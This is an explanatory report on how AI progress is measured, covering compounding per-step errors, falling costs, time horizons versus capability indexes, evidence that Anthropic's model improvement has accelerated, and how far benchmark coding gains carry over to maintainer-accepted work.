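A tenfold cut in errors matters most when a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how much. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length of chain that it completes with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

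H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to minus the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the chain about ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the chain from 69 steps to 693, even though the gain is less than one percentage point and could pass for noise on a short benchmark. The effect is much weaker for an unreliable model, where going from 50% to 60% lengthens the chain from 1 step to 1.4.

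Sinha and colleagues also use the formula in reverse, to show how a test of single steps could make steady progress look like a slowdown. For the chain to double in each generation, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, so the gain per generation shrinks from 21 percentage points to 2.

The task used to test real models was so simple that neither planning nor knowledge should be an obstacle. The model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 turns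 to fall that far. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though with at most four sizes per family this is only suggestive.

The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers. When the record contained no errors, accuracy on the 100th turn was still lower than at the start, so the record's length explained some of the drop. When they added wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they added more. They call this effect self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long error-free record almost perfectly but were still less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, possibly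 because their reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers.

Sinha and colleagues then measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the formula applied here, GPT-5 would have an accuracy of about 99.99% per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 99.81%. The difference would be less than 0.2 percentage points, although GPT-5 managed 18 times as many additions.

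Real tasks are less uniform than a list of sums. Models can often notice and undo a mistake, so they can complete longer chains of steps than the formula predicts. The steps also differ in difficulty, and one hard step can matter more than all the easy ones. Suppose a task has 69 routine steps and one that the model gets right 20% of the time. A model that is 99% reliable on each routine step completes the whole task 10% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 19% of the time. The tenfold cut in routine errors less than doubles the success rate because most of the remaining failures come from the hard step.

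Agents' results on longer tasks also depart from the formula. Ord had proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person, which is the same formula with minutes in place of steps. This implies that an agent with a 50% horizon of 70 minutes has a 99% horizon of one minute. But in his discussion with Tremlett, Ord accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. One likely reason is that a model fails the hardest tasks of a given length early, so the tasks it is still working on later are mostly easier. Hamilton's curve and METR's give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20, so orders of magnitude in reliability are hardest to measure at the levels cautious users care about most.

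The value of a tenfold cut in errors also depends on the task. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where everything may depend on the last fraction of a percent of reliability, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% could decide whether an airline can use the autopilot. A research group whose model makes a real discovery in one attempt out of 50 probably cares much less about the 49 failures.

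### The price of a fixed result

Claims about price are easier to interpret, because the result stays the same and only the price changes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the prices that companies charged per token (a word or piece of a word) from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond or OTIS Mock AIME fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a result that costs $100 now would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two.

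Some earlier estimates were far higher. Ben Cottier's talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to pricing whole benchmark runs. A reasoning model can have a lower price per token than an older model and still cost more to run, because it writes many more tokens. They also studied a later period and included many more models.

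Some estimates fall well outside the range of five to ten. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over two years, those rates compound to factors of nearly 1,000 and about 3. On SWE-bench Verified, the data are too thin to establish that the price fell at all. Some of the decline came from cheaper chips and stronger competition between sellers. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The price still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

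Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on the latest models stayed flat or rose, because those models were often larger and reasoned at greater length. A run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars for some of them. People who always used the best model therefore saved nothing from the steep fall in the price of last year's performance. Gundlach and colleagues recommend publishing costs alongside scores, because a gain that takes far more computing is a smaller practical advance than it appears from the score alone.

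### A straight line and an exponential curve

The frontier has risen in a nearly straight line on Epoch's index, which looks like steady improvement, but it curves sharply upwards on METR's chart when hours are plotted on a linear axis. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (4 August 2026), Gregory Lewis argues that these are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

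The data largely support him. When Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's horizons, they found a nearly straight-line relationship between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, which accounted for 85% of the variation. Their formula gives the horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the capability value. On the public index, the horizon is about 8 minutes at 130 points, 38 minutes at 140 and 3 hours at 150. Every ten points multiply the horizon by 4.7, so if scores rise at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially.

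METR's own results show the same pattern. Lewis found that the share of METR's tasks a model completes is almost enough to calculate its time horizon, and that each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon.

Epoch's straight line could also be described as exponential progress, because each fixed gain on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Lewis uses chess to show why such factors shouldn't be treated as measures of capability. The best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning could be a million to one or higher, but he is reluctant to call them a million times better at chess.

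Lewis suggests that horizons grow so much faster than scores because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He can answer a times-table question far faster than a child who hasn't memorised it, but he might need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Psychologists often model completion times this way. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's code, which surely doesn't make them ten times as capable. If Lewis is right, much of the exponential shape reflects how people's working time varies with difficulty, and would appear in any measure based on that time.

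Treating the time horizon itself as capability leads to odd conclusions. Lewis uses METR estimates of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so a single version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the update is an advance of 1.3, compared with about nine from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to Opus 4.5.

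Lewis admits that this example may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its estimate was very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon its gain was only about 40% of all earlier progress. But the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 also exceeds all earlier progress, on both horizons and with narrower intervals. This happens on any exponential curve, because the latest doubling always adds as much as everything before it. If horizons double every six months, any seven months bring more progress than all the time before them.

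The usual caveats about METR's tasks don't solve the problem. If messy work shortens every time horizon by the same proportion, the last increase is still larger than all the others combined. Only a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one, changes the comparison, but Lewis doesn't show that a logarithmic scale is the right choice. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, which suggests that equal multiples of time aren't equal steps in difficulty either.

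### Whether time and money are the real units

One reply is that people pay for work, often by the hour, rather than for capability in the abstract. On this view, a model that can do tasks twice as long is twice as useful, so exponential growth in task length is also exponential growth in usefulness.

Ben West, one of the researchers behind METR's time-horizon paper, examined this assumption in the discussion with Tremlett and Ord. At a constant hourly wage, a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, but West thought this simplification was implausible. Suppose an office spends 40% of its working time on tasks of up to an hour, 30% on tasks of one to four hours, 20% on tasks of four to 16 hours, and 10% on longer ones. When the horizon rises from one hour to four, the model can attempt another 30% of the work. The next fourfold gain adds 20%, and all later gains together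 can add only 10%. In this case, the horizon grows exponentially while its usefulness levels off. Later gains could instead matter most in a business whose customers pay only for finished projects that take a month.

The link between hours and money is stronger for a single task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calculates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this proportion hasn't risen as models have improved. If a person costs $100 an hour, a four-hour task costs $400 for a person and about $12 for a model, while a 12-hour task costs $1,200 and about $36. The saving per task therefore grows in proportion to the horizon. Ord suspects that the cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of their tasks, though he calls his evidence weak and noisy. Redwood's figure also covers only successful runs,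 so a buyer has to add the cost of failed runs and of identifying them.

Revenue is already in dollars, but it is only loosely related to capability. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, observes that horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, and leans towards treating this as a coincidence. OpenAI has published charts showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year, and suggested that more compute leads to more revenue. Ord was sceptical, because revenue would have to rise in exact proportion to compute even though loss falls only with the 0.05 power of compute. He thought it more likely that growing revenue was paying for the compute. Revenue is also a bad quantity to extrapolate. A reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three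 years.

Although Lewis criticizes the economic view, he considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because it is obvious why anyone should care about them. But the price a company will pay for a better model measures what the improvement is worth to that company, not how much more capable the model is. A slightly better model can be worth a lot to a firm if it wins the firm a large contract.

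Lewis concedes that the numbers are consistent with capability growing exponentially and human intuition compressing it, much as our eyes and ears compress brightness and loudness. But the same scale would have to apply to people, so a child who goes from times tables to a doctorate would have become many orders of magnitude better at mathematics. On that scale, "1,000 times better" is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because a model could be 1,000 times better than the average expert and still be far from the best one.

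### Choosing a description

Vaintrob's rule that arithmetic on scores means little without natural units is a good guide to when to describe progress in factors of ten. Such factors suit compute, errors per step, prices and task lengths, but not index points or most benchmark scores.

| Question | Suitable description |
|---|---|
| How fast are developers scaling up training? | Raw compute, as a yearly factor |
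| Can a model run a long routine process unattended? | Errors per step, in factors of ten |
| When will today's best result be cheap? | Price of that result, as a yearly factor |
| How long a task can a model take on? | Hours, with the success rate |
| Is one model clearly better than another overall? | Index points, with the uncertainty |
| Is an upgrade worth buying? | Money saved or earned |

Whether to measure progress in the time horizon in hours or in doublings depends on the purpose. A manager with a ten-hour job to delegate needs to know the hours, because the difference between 293 and 719 minutes could determine whether it is worth trying a model at all. Someone comparing progress in 2023 with progress in 2026 should count doublings, because counting hours gained nearly always makes the latest period look like the most important.

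## How a change in the pace of progress is detected

To find out whether progress has sped up, researchers plot models' scores against their release dates, fit one straight line to an earlier period and another to a later one, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. If a company's best score rises by 12 points in one year and 24 in the next, the ratio is 2, meaning progress was twice as fast in the second year.

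This ratio doesn't depend on the scale's unit or its zero. Converting from Ho and colleagues' original scale to Epoch's public index multiplies both slopes by about 24, so their ratio stays the same, and moving the zero changes neither slope. But the ratio does depend on whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains. If the frontier goes from 130 to 140 to 150 on the index in equal periods, its pace on the index is steady. By Ho and colleagues' formula, though, the time horizon grows by about 30 minutes in the first period and about 140 in the second, so the pace in minutes more than quadruples. Uneven steps can also make a steady pace look like an acceleration. If each point above 140 represents half as much improvement as each point below it, a company that doubles its points per year on passing 140 is still improving at the same rate.

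With few models, the slopes are uncertain. If five models come out at equal intervals over a year, and random error moves each score about 2 points from the true trend, the standard error of the fitted slope is about 2.5 points a year. If the same five models come out at equal intervals over six months, the standard error is about 5 points a year. The latest period, which people most want to know about, is usually the shortest.

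The analyst also has to choose the date of the break. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic splits its line at an earlier model and divides the slope after that model by the slope before it. This works well if there was a reason to pick that model in advance. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest ratio will often find an apparent acceleration in pure noise.

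### Epoch's test of eight curves

A flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a straight line does, so a good fit is weak evidence of acceleration. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI instead asked which curve best predicts models that came out later.

The study used four measures: Epoch's general index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and another built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest-growing was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The others fell in between and included several gradually steepening curves, a line with at most one break, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Epoch fitted each curve to the earliest few models, predicted the scores of later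 ones, then added one more model and repeated this. It had decided in advance that its main test would be the prediction error over the next six months.

On three of the four measures, the single line did worse than curves that allow progress to speed up. The pair of lines did best across those three measures. Reasoning models started above the older trend, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast.

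There is better evidence that progress accelerated than there is for the size of the acceleration. Several other curves predicted about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a growth rate. An earlier Epoch analysis put the 2024 acceleration in METR's horizons at only 40%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that different curve shapes fit METR's data almost equally well, so a forecast based on the data depends mostly on which shape the forecaster picks.

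WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

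The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers have trained models most intensively. The measures also overlap, so their results aren't fully independent. FrontierMath, for example, contributes to both the general index and the maths index. "Reasoning model" is a loose label for several changes that arrived within a few months of one another, and the study can't separate their effects.

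### Whether new tests caused the bend

Lewis's point that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart suggests a rival explanation for the 2024 bend. When reasoning models appeared, researchers wrote harder reasoning tests to separate the best ones. Once included in the measures, those tests showed large gaps between models in the skills that developers were improving fastest. Equally large improvements before 2024 may have gone unrecorded because no test covered them well. The line would then steepen even if the pace of progress hadn't changed.

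If he is right, the agreement between Epoch's index and METR's horizons only weakly supports an acceleration, because new tests could have made both trends steeper at the same time. His main evidence, which he calls far from conclusive, is that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do.

METR's change of task suite gives a rough idea of how large such an effect can be. For the same models, the new suite raised the measured pace of progress since 2023 by 26%. A distortion of that size would matter a lot to a claimed 40% rise in pace, but it would explain only a small part of a twofold or threefold rise.

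The WeirdML result fits both explanations. Lewis's predicts no bend on a benchmark whose tasks stay the same, and Epoch's predicts none because developers weren't training for that kind of task. A better test would be an unchanged benchmark with tasks that range from easy to hard, in a field where developers did train heavily, but few benchmarks last long enough.

Pretraining loss, measured after the main training run, avoids the problem of changing benchmarks. OpenAI recently published a graph of this measure for its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. On this measure, progress sped up in 2026, well after the bend in the capability indexes.

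That doesn't refute the 2024 acceleration, because developers add reasoning after pretraining and the base model's loss can't reflect it. It is some evidence that the more recent pick-up isn't only a product of new benchmarks. But Ord suspects the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it had little held-out text to test on. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss unless someone corrects for it.

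### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Epoch's study used public data. METR used internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR received free tokens but no payment.

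METR measured the pace of progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only statistical error, and the estimate also changes with the choice of models and method.

| Estimate | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 |
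| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Ord's reading, with a one-off jump for Mythos | 1.4 |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement draws partly on evidence METR couldn't publish. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how much work on messier tasks has sped up.

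The mix of benchmarks also affects whether an index shows acceleration. Anthropic's index and Epoch's have disagreed about recent acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. An index with more software tasks could rise faster for Anthropic because Claude models are relatively strong at coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that their weakness in mathematics may also be shrinking. Repairing a weakness can raise a general score quickly for a while.

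The exact ratio matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Data with this much uncertainty can't distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible, in a companion review titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

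### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and the causes add up without interacting, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Part of the argument is by elimination. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. As Rodriguez explains, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the line steepens at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Staff also described large gains in their own work, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated their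 informal poll answers as very weak evidence.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster.

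METR's access makes its judgement more reliable than an outsider's guess, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for believing in the acceleration. But METR says that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might have caused new disagreements as well as resolving existing ones.

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, because a low starting slope inflates the ratio. It may also have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or if the index has missed growth in the models' real-world abilities.

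### Jumps, unreleased models and release dates

A single jump can look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a company releases five models over a year, one every three months. Their scores rise steadily at 10 points a year, except for one extra jump of 5 points at the third model. A straight line fitted to the five scores rises by 16 points a year, 1.6 times the underlying pace.

Ord thinks something like this happened with Claude Mythos, which came from a much larger training run than its predecessors. Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 give this some support. Its best models up to Opus 4.6 had been gaining about 13.6 points a year on its index, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the trend. Even after allowing for a jump, Ord estimates that the pace rose to 1.4 times the old one.

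Three unreleased models are the main evidence that progress did not just jump once and then return to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal ones rule this out. Three models from a few months are too little data to estimate a slope reliably, but leaving them out would also have been misleading, because a company that holds back its best models looks slower than it is.

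Unreleased models also create a problem with dates. Suppose a company gains 14 points a year and releases each model four months after training it. If researchers date the older models by release and the newest, unreleased one by the end of training, the newest appears four months too early relative to the others. Over a one-year period, this adds nearly 5 points to the apparent gain, so steady progress looks a third faster than it is. Researchers can avoid this by using the same kind of date throughout or by comparing only released models.

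More frequent releases can have a similar effect. Suppose a company's internal capability grows by exactly 12 points a year, and it releases one model each January for two years, then one a month. The average score of its best available model rises by 12 points from the first year to the second, by 17.5 from the second to the third, and by 12 again from the third to the fourth. The extra 5.5 points are a real gain for customers, who no longer wait up to a year for improvements the company already has, but they don't come from faster research.

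Epoch AI guarded against this by repeating its analysis in several ways. One version drew a straight line between successive record scores instead of holding the old record until the next release, which removes the false acceleration in the example. Some versions also gave each day equal weight, so that a month with many releases didn't count for more than a month with few. Epoch's broad conclusions stayed the same, so release frequency probably doesn't explain the 2024 bend.

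### Catching up with a rival

A company that starts behind can speed up while the frontier keeps its old pace. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and a company 10 points behind catches up within a year, the company gains 24 points, 1.7 times its previous pace. This is one reason to take seriously the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the second is right, the comparison with rivals understates how much Anthropic has sped up. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced.

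If a company's progress speeds up simply because it is catching up, the speedup should end when it reaches the frontier. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a version of catching up in which the faster pace continues. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, in which case its trend line would stay steep after it caught up, but coding agents wouldn't be the cause. In Epoch's public data, the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, whose slope roughly doubled when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's slope didn't change then, but it also roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the frontier isn't moving at four times its original pace.

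The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because late 2025 is when Claude became a capable coding agent and also, according to nostalgebraist, when the newer training methods took effect at Anthropic. The two are hard to separate even in principle, since reinforcement learning helps make a good coding agent. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration, and that AI's share has grown since.

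OpenAI reports gains of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch index, 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. With only a handful of models, the difference could easily be noise, and points on the two versions of the index may not be exactly the same size.

OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, so if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace from October 2025, one might expect a clearer bend in OpenAI's scores. The lack of one is weak evidence for nostalgebraist's explanation. Agent use at OpenAI was still growing fast in the autumn of 2026 and models take months to build, so any large effect may not have reached the scores yet.

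### More inputs or more productive research

Even a real acceleration doesn't show that research has become more productive, because a company can also speed up by spending more. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growing inputs explain much of the rise. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports a similar objection from sceptics of METR's study, who say Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

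METR ruled out training compute as the cause, and Ho and colleagues' formula shows why training compute alone is an unlikely explanation. On their estimates, fourfold yearly growth in training compute adds about 0.23 units of capability a year, and better algorithms add about 0.30. Doubling that total through training compute alone would require compute to grow more than 90-fold a year, which would be hard to overlook in a company's accounts. Doubling it through algorithms alone would require them to improve about 2.8 times as fast. These figures describe the frontier as a whole and are very uncertain.

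Companies also need compute for experiments, however, and a company that runs three times as many should find better algorithms sooner, even if it learns no more from each one than before. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this effect.

Agents complicate the accounting further, because their work is both AI assistance and a purchased input. OpenAI reports that its agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each day a researcher works. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use cost about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. If a similar increase at Anthropic made its models improve faster, METR would attribute the gain to AI, but an economist could attribute it to a larger research budget.

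If the pace of progress depends mainly on a growing budget, it should slow once spending levels off, but if better models make each dollar of research produce more progress, the pace could keep rising on a flat budget. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how much progress Anthropic gets from a given amount of computing and staff time, and how that has changed as its agents have improved. METR saw data on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on agents, but Anthropic redacted a detailed description of that data.

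## How far benchmark gains carry over to real work

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before applies only to well-specified tasks, and much of people's work isn't well specified. Lee points out that a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people, that its goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. People who notice a smaller gain in their own work than a launch table reports may therefore be right, even if every score in the table is accurate.

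There is strong evidence that models are less useful than their benchmark scores suggest, but much weaker evidence that their usefulness is also growing more slowly than those scores. Suppose a score rises from 40% to 80%, and only half of the answers that pass are good enough to use. The share of usable answers then rises from 20% to 40%, which is a smaller gain in points, but it still doubles, as the score did. If the usable share rises only from 20% to 25%, its growth is slower too, and most of the benchmark gain hasn't reached the user.

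### Code that passes the tests but not the review

METR (March 2026) compared the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change, though they could sometimes have guessed.

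Maintainers can also refuse good work, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if a model's changes pass the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its changes on 24%, the corrected rate is 24/0.68, or 35%, and the gap shrinks from 36 points to 25. The actual average gap was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 after it. Even with the correction, about half of the changes that passed the tests weren't fit to merge.

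The size of the gap is less certain than METR's error bars suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap in the example between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this made the models look better.

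METR counted every change that failed the automated tests as one the maintainers would reject. This could understate the models' performance, since such tests can be too strict, as OpenAI notes. When maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks for METR, they found valid work on only one task. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results, though the sample was small and not random.

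The maintainers rejected changes for reasons ranging from poor style to not fixing the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Developers would have noticed that improvement if they were happy to tidy up the code, but would have seen almost none if they wanted finished work. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, so its test scores overstated its performance on real work by more than theirs did.

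METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The result is mainly evidence against assuming that a score of 60% means 60% of first attempts will be ready to use.

### A lower level and an uncertain trend

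METR also converted both standards into time horizons, by fitting success against task length much as it does for its main chart.

| Model | 50% horizon, automated tests | 50% horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

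Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls to about a sixth of its original length. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the horizon grows nearly tenfold when measured by the tests but does not grow when measured by the maintainers' decisions.

The data are too thin to conclude that real progress has been much slower. SWE-bench gives human times only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and its tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to find some of these horizons. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times is about 160 months wide. The fit also appears to use the maintainers' decisions without the correction for human changes, which would make the right-hand column too low. METR considers the lower level the only robust finding.

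The corrected acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference is less than two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

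Even if benchmark scores clearly rise by more percentage points than the share of changes maintainers accept, the reason could be that maintainers always reject the same fraction of the changes that pass the benchmark. If they reject half, a team that gives a model 100 tasks a month gets half the extra finished work it would expect from the scores. The doubling time is the same for both measures, so a forecaster can use either to estimate when models will do twice as much usable work.

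### What OpenAI's researchers ask for

Data from inside companies avoid some of these problems because the tasks are ones people needed done. In its November 2026 report, OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents completed researchers' tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

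These figures are still estimates. In an earlier version of the data, described in OpenAI's September report, an AI agent classified each session as a success or failure, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Those sessions probably included a lot of messy work, so leaving them out may have raised the success rate. The task lengths were also estimated. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that version had needed at least one human intervention in the previous six months, so the agent often hadn't succeeded on its own.

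The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
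| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The agents succeed about four times out of five when monitoring training runs, but only one time in four when writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. An engineer who uses them for one task and a colleague who uses them for the other could disagree completely about how good the agents are without either being mistaken. Success rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure.

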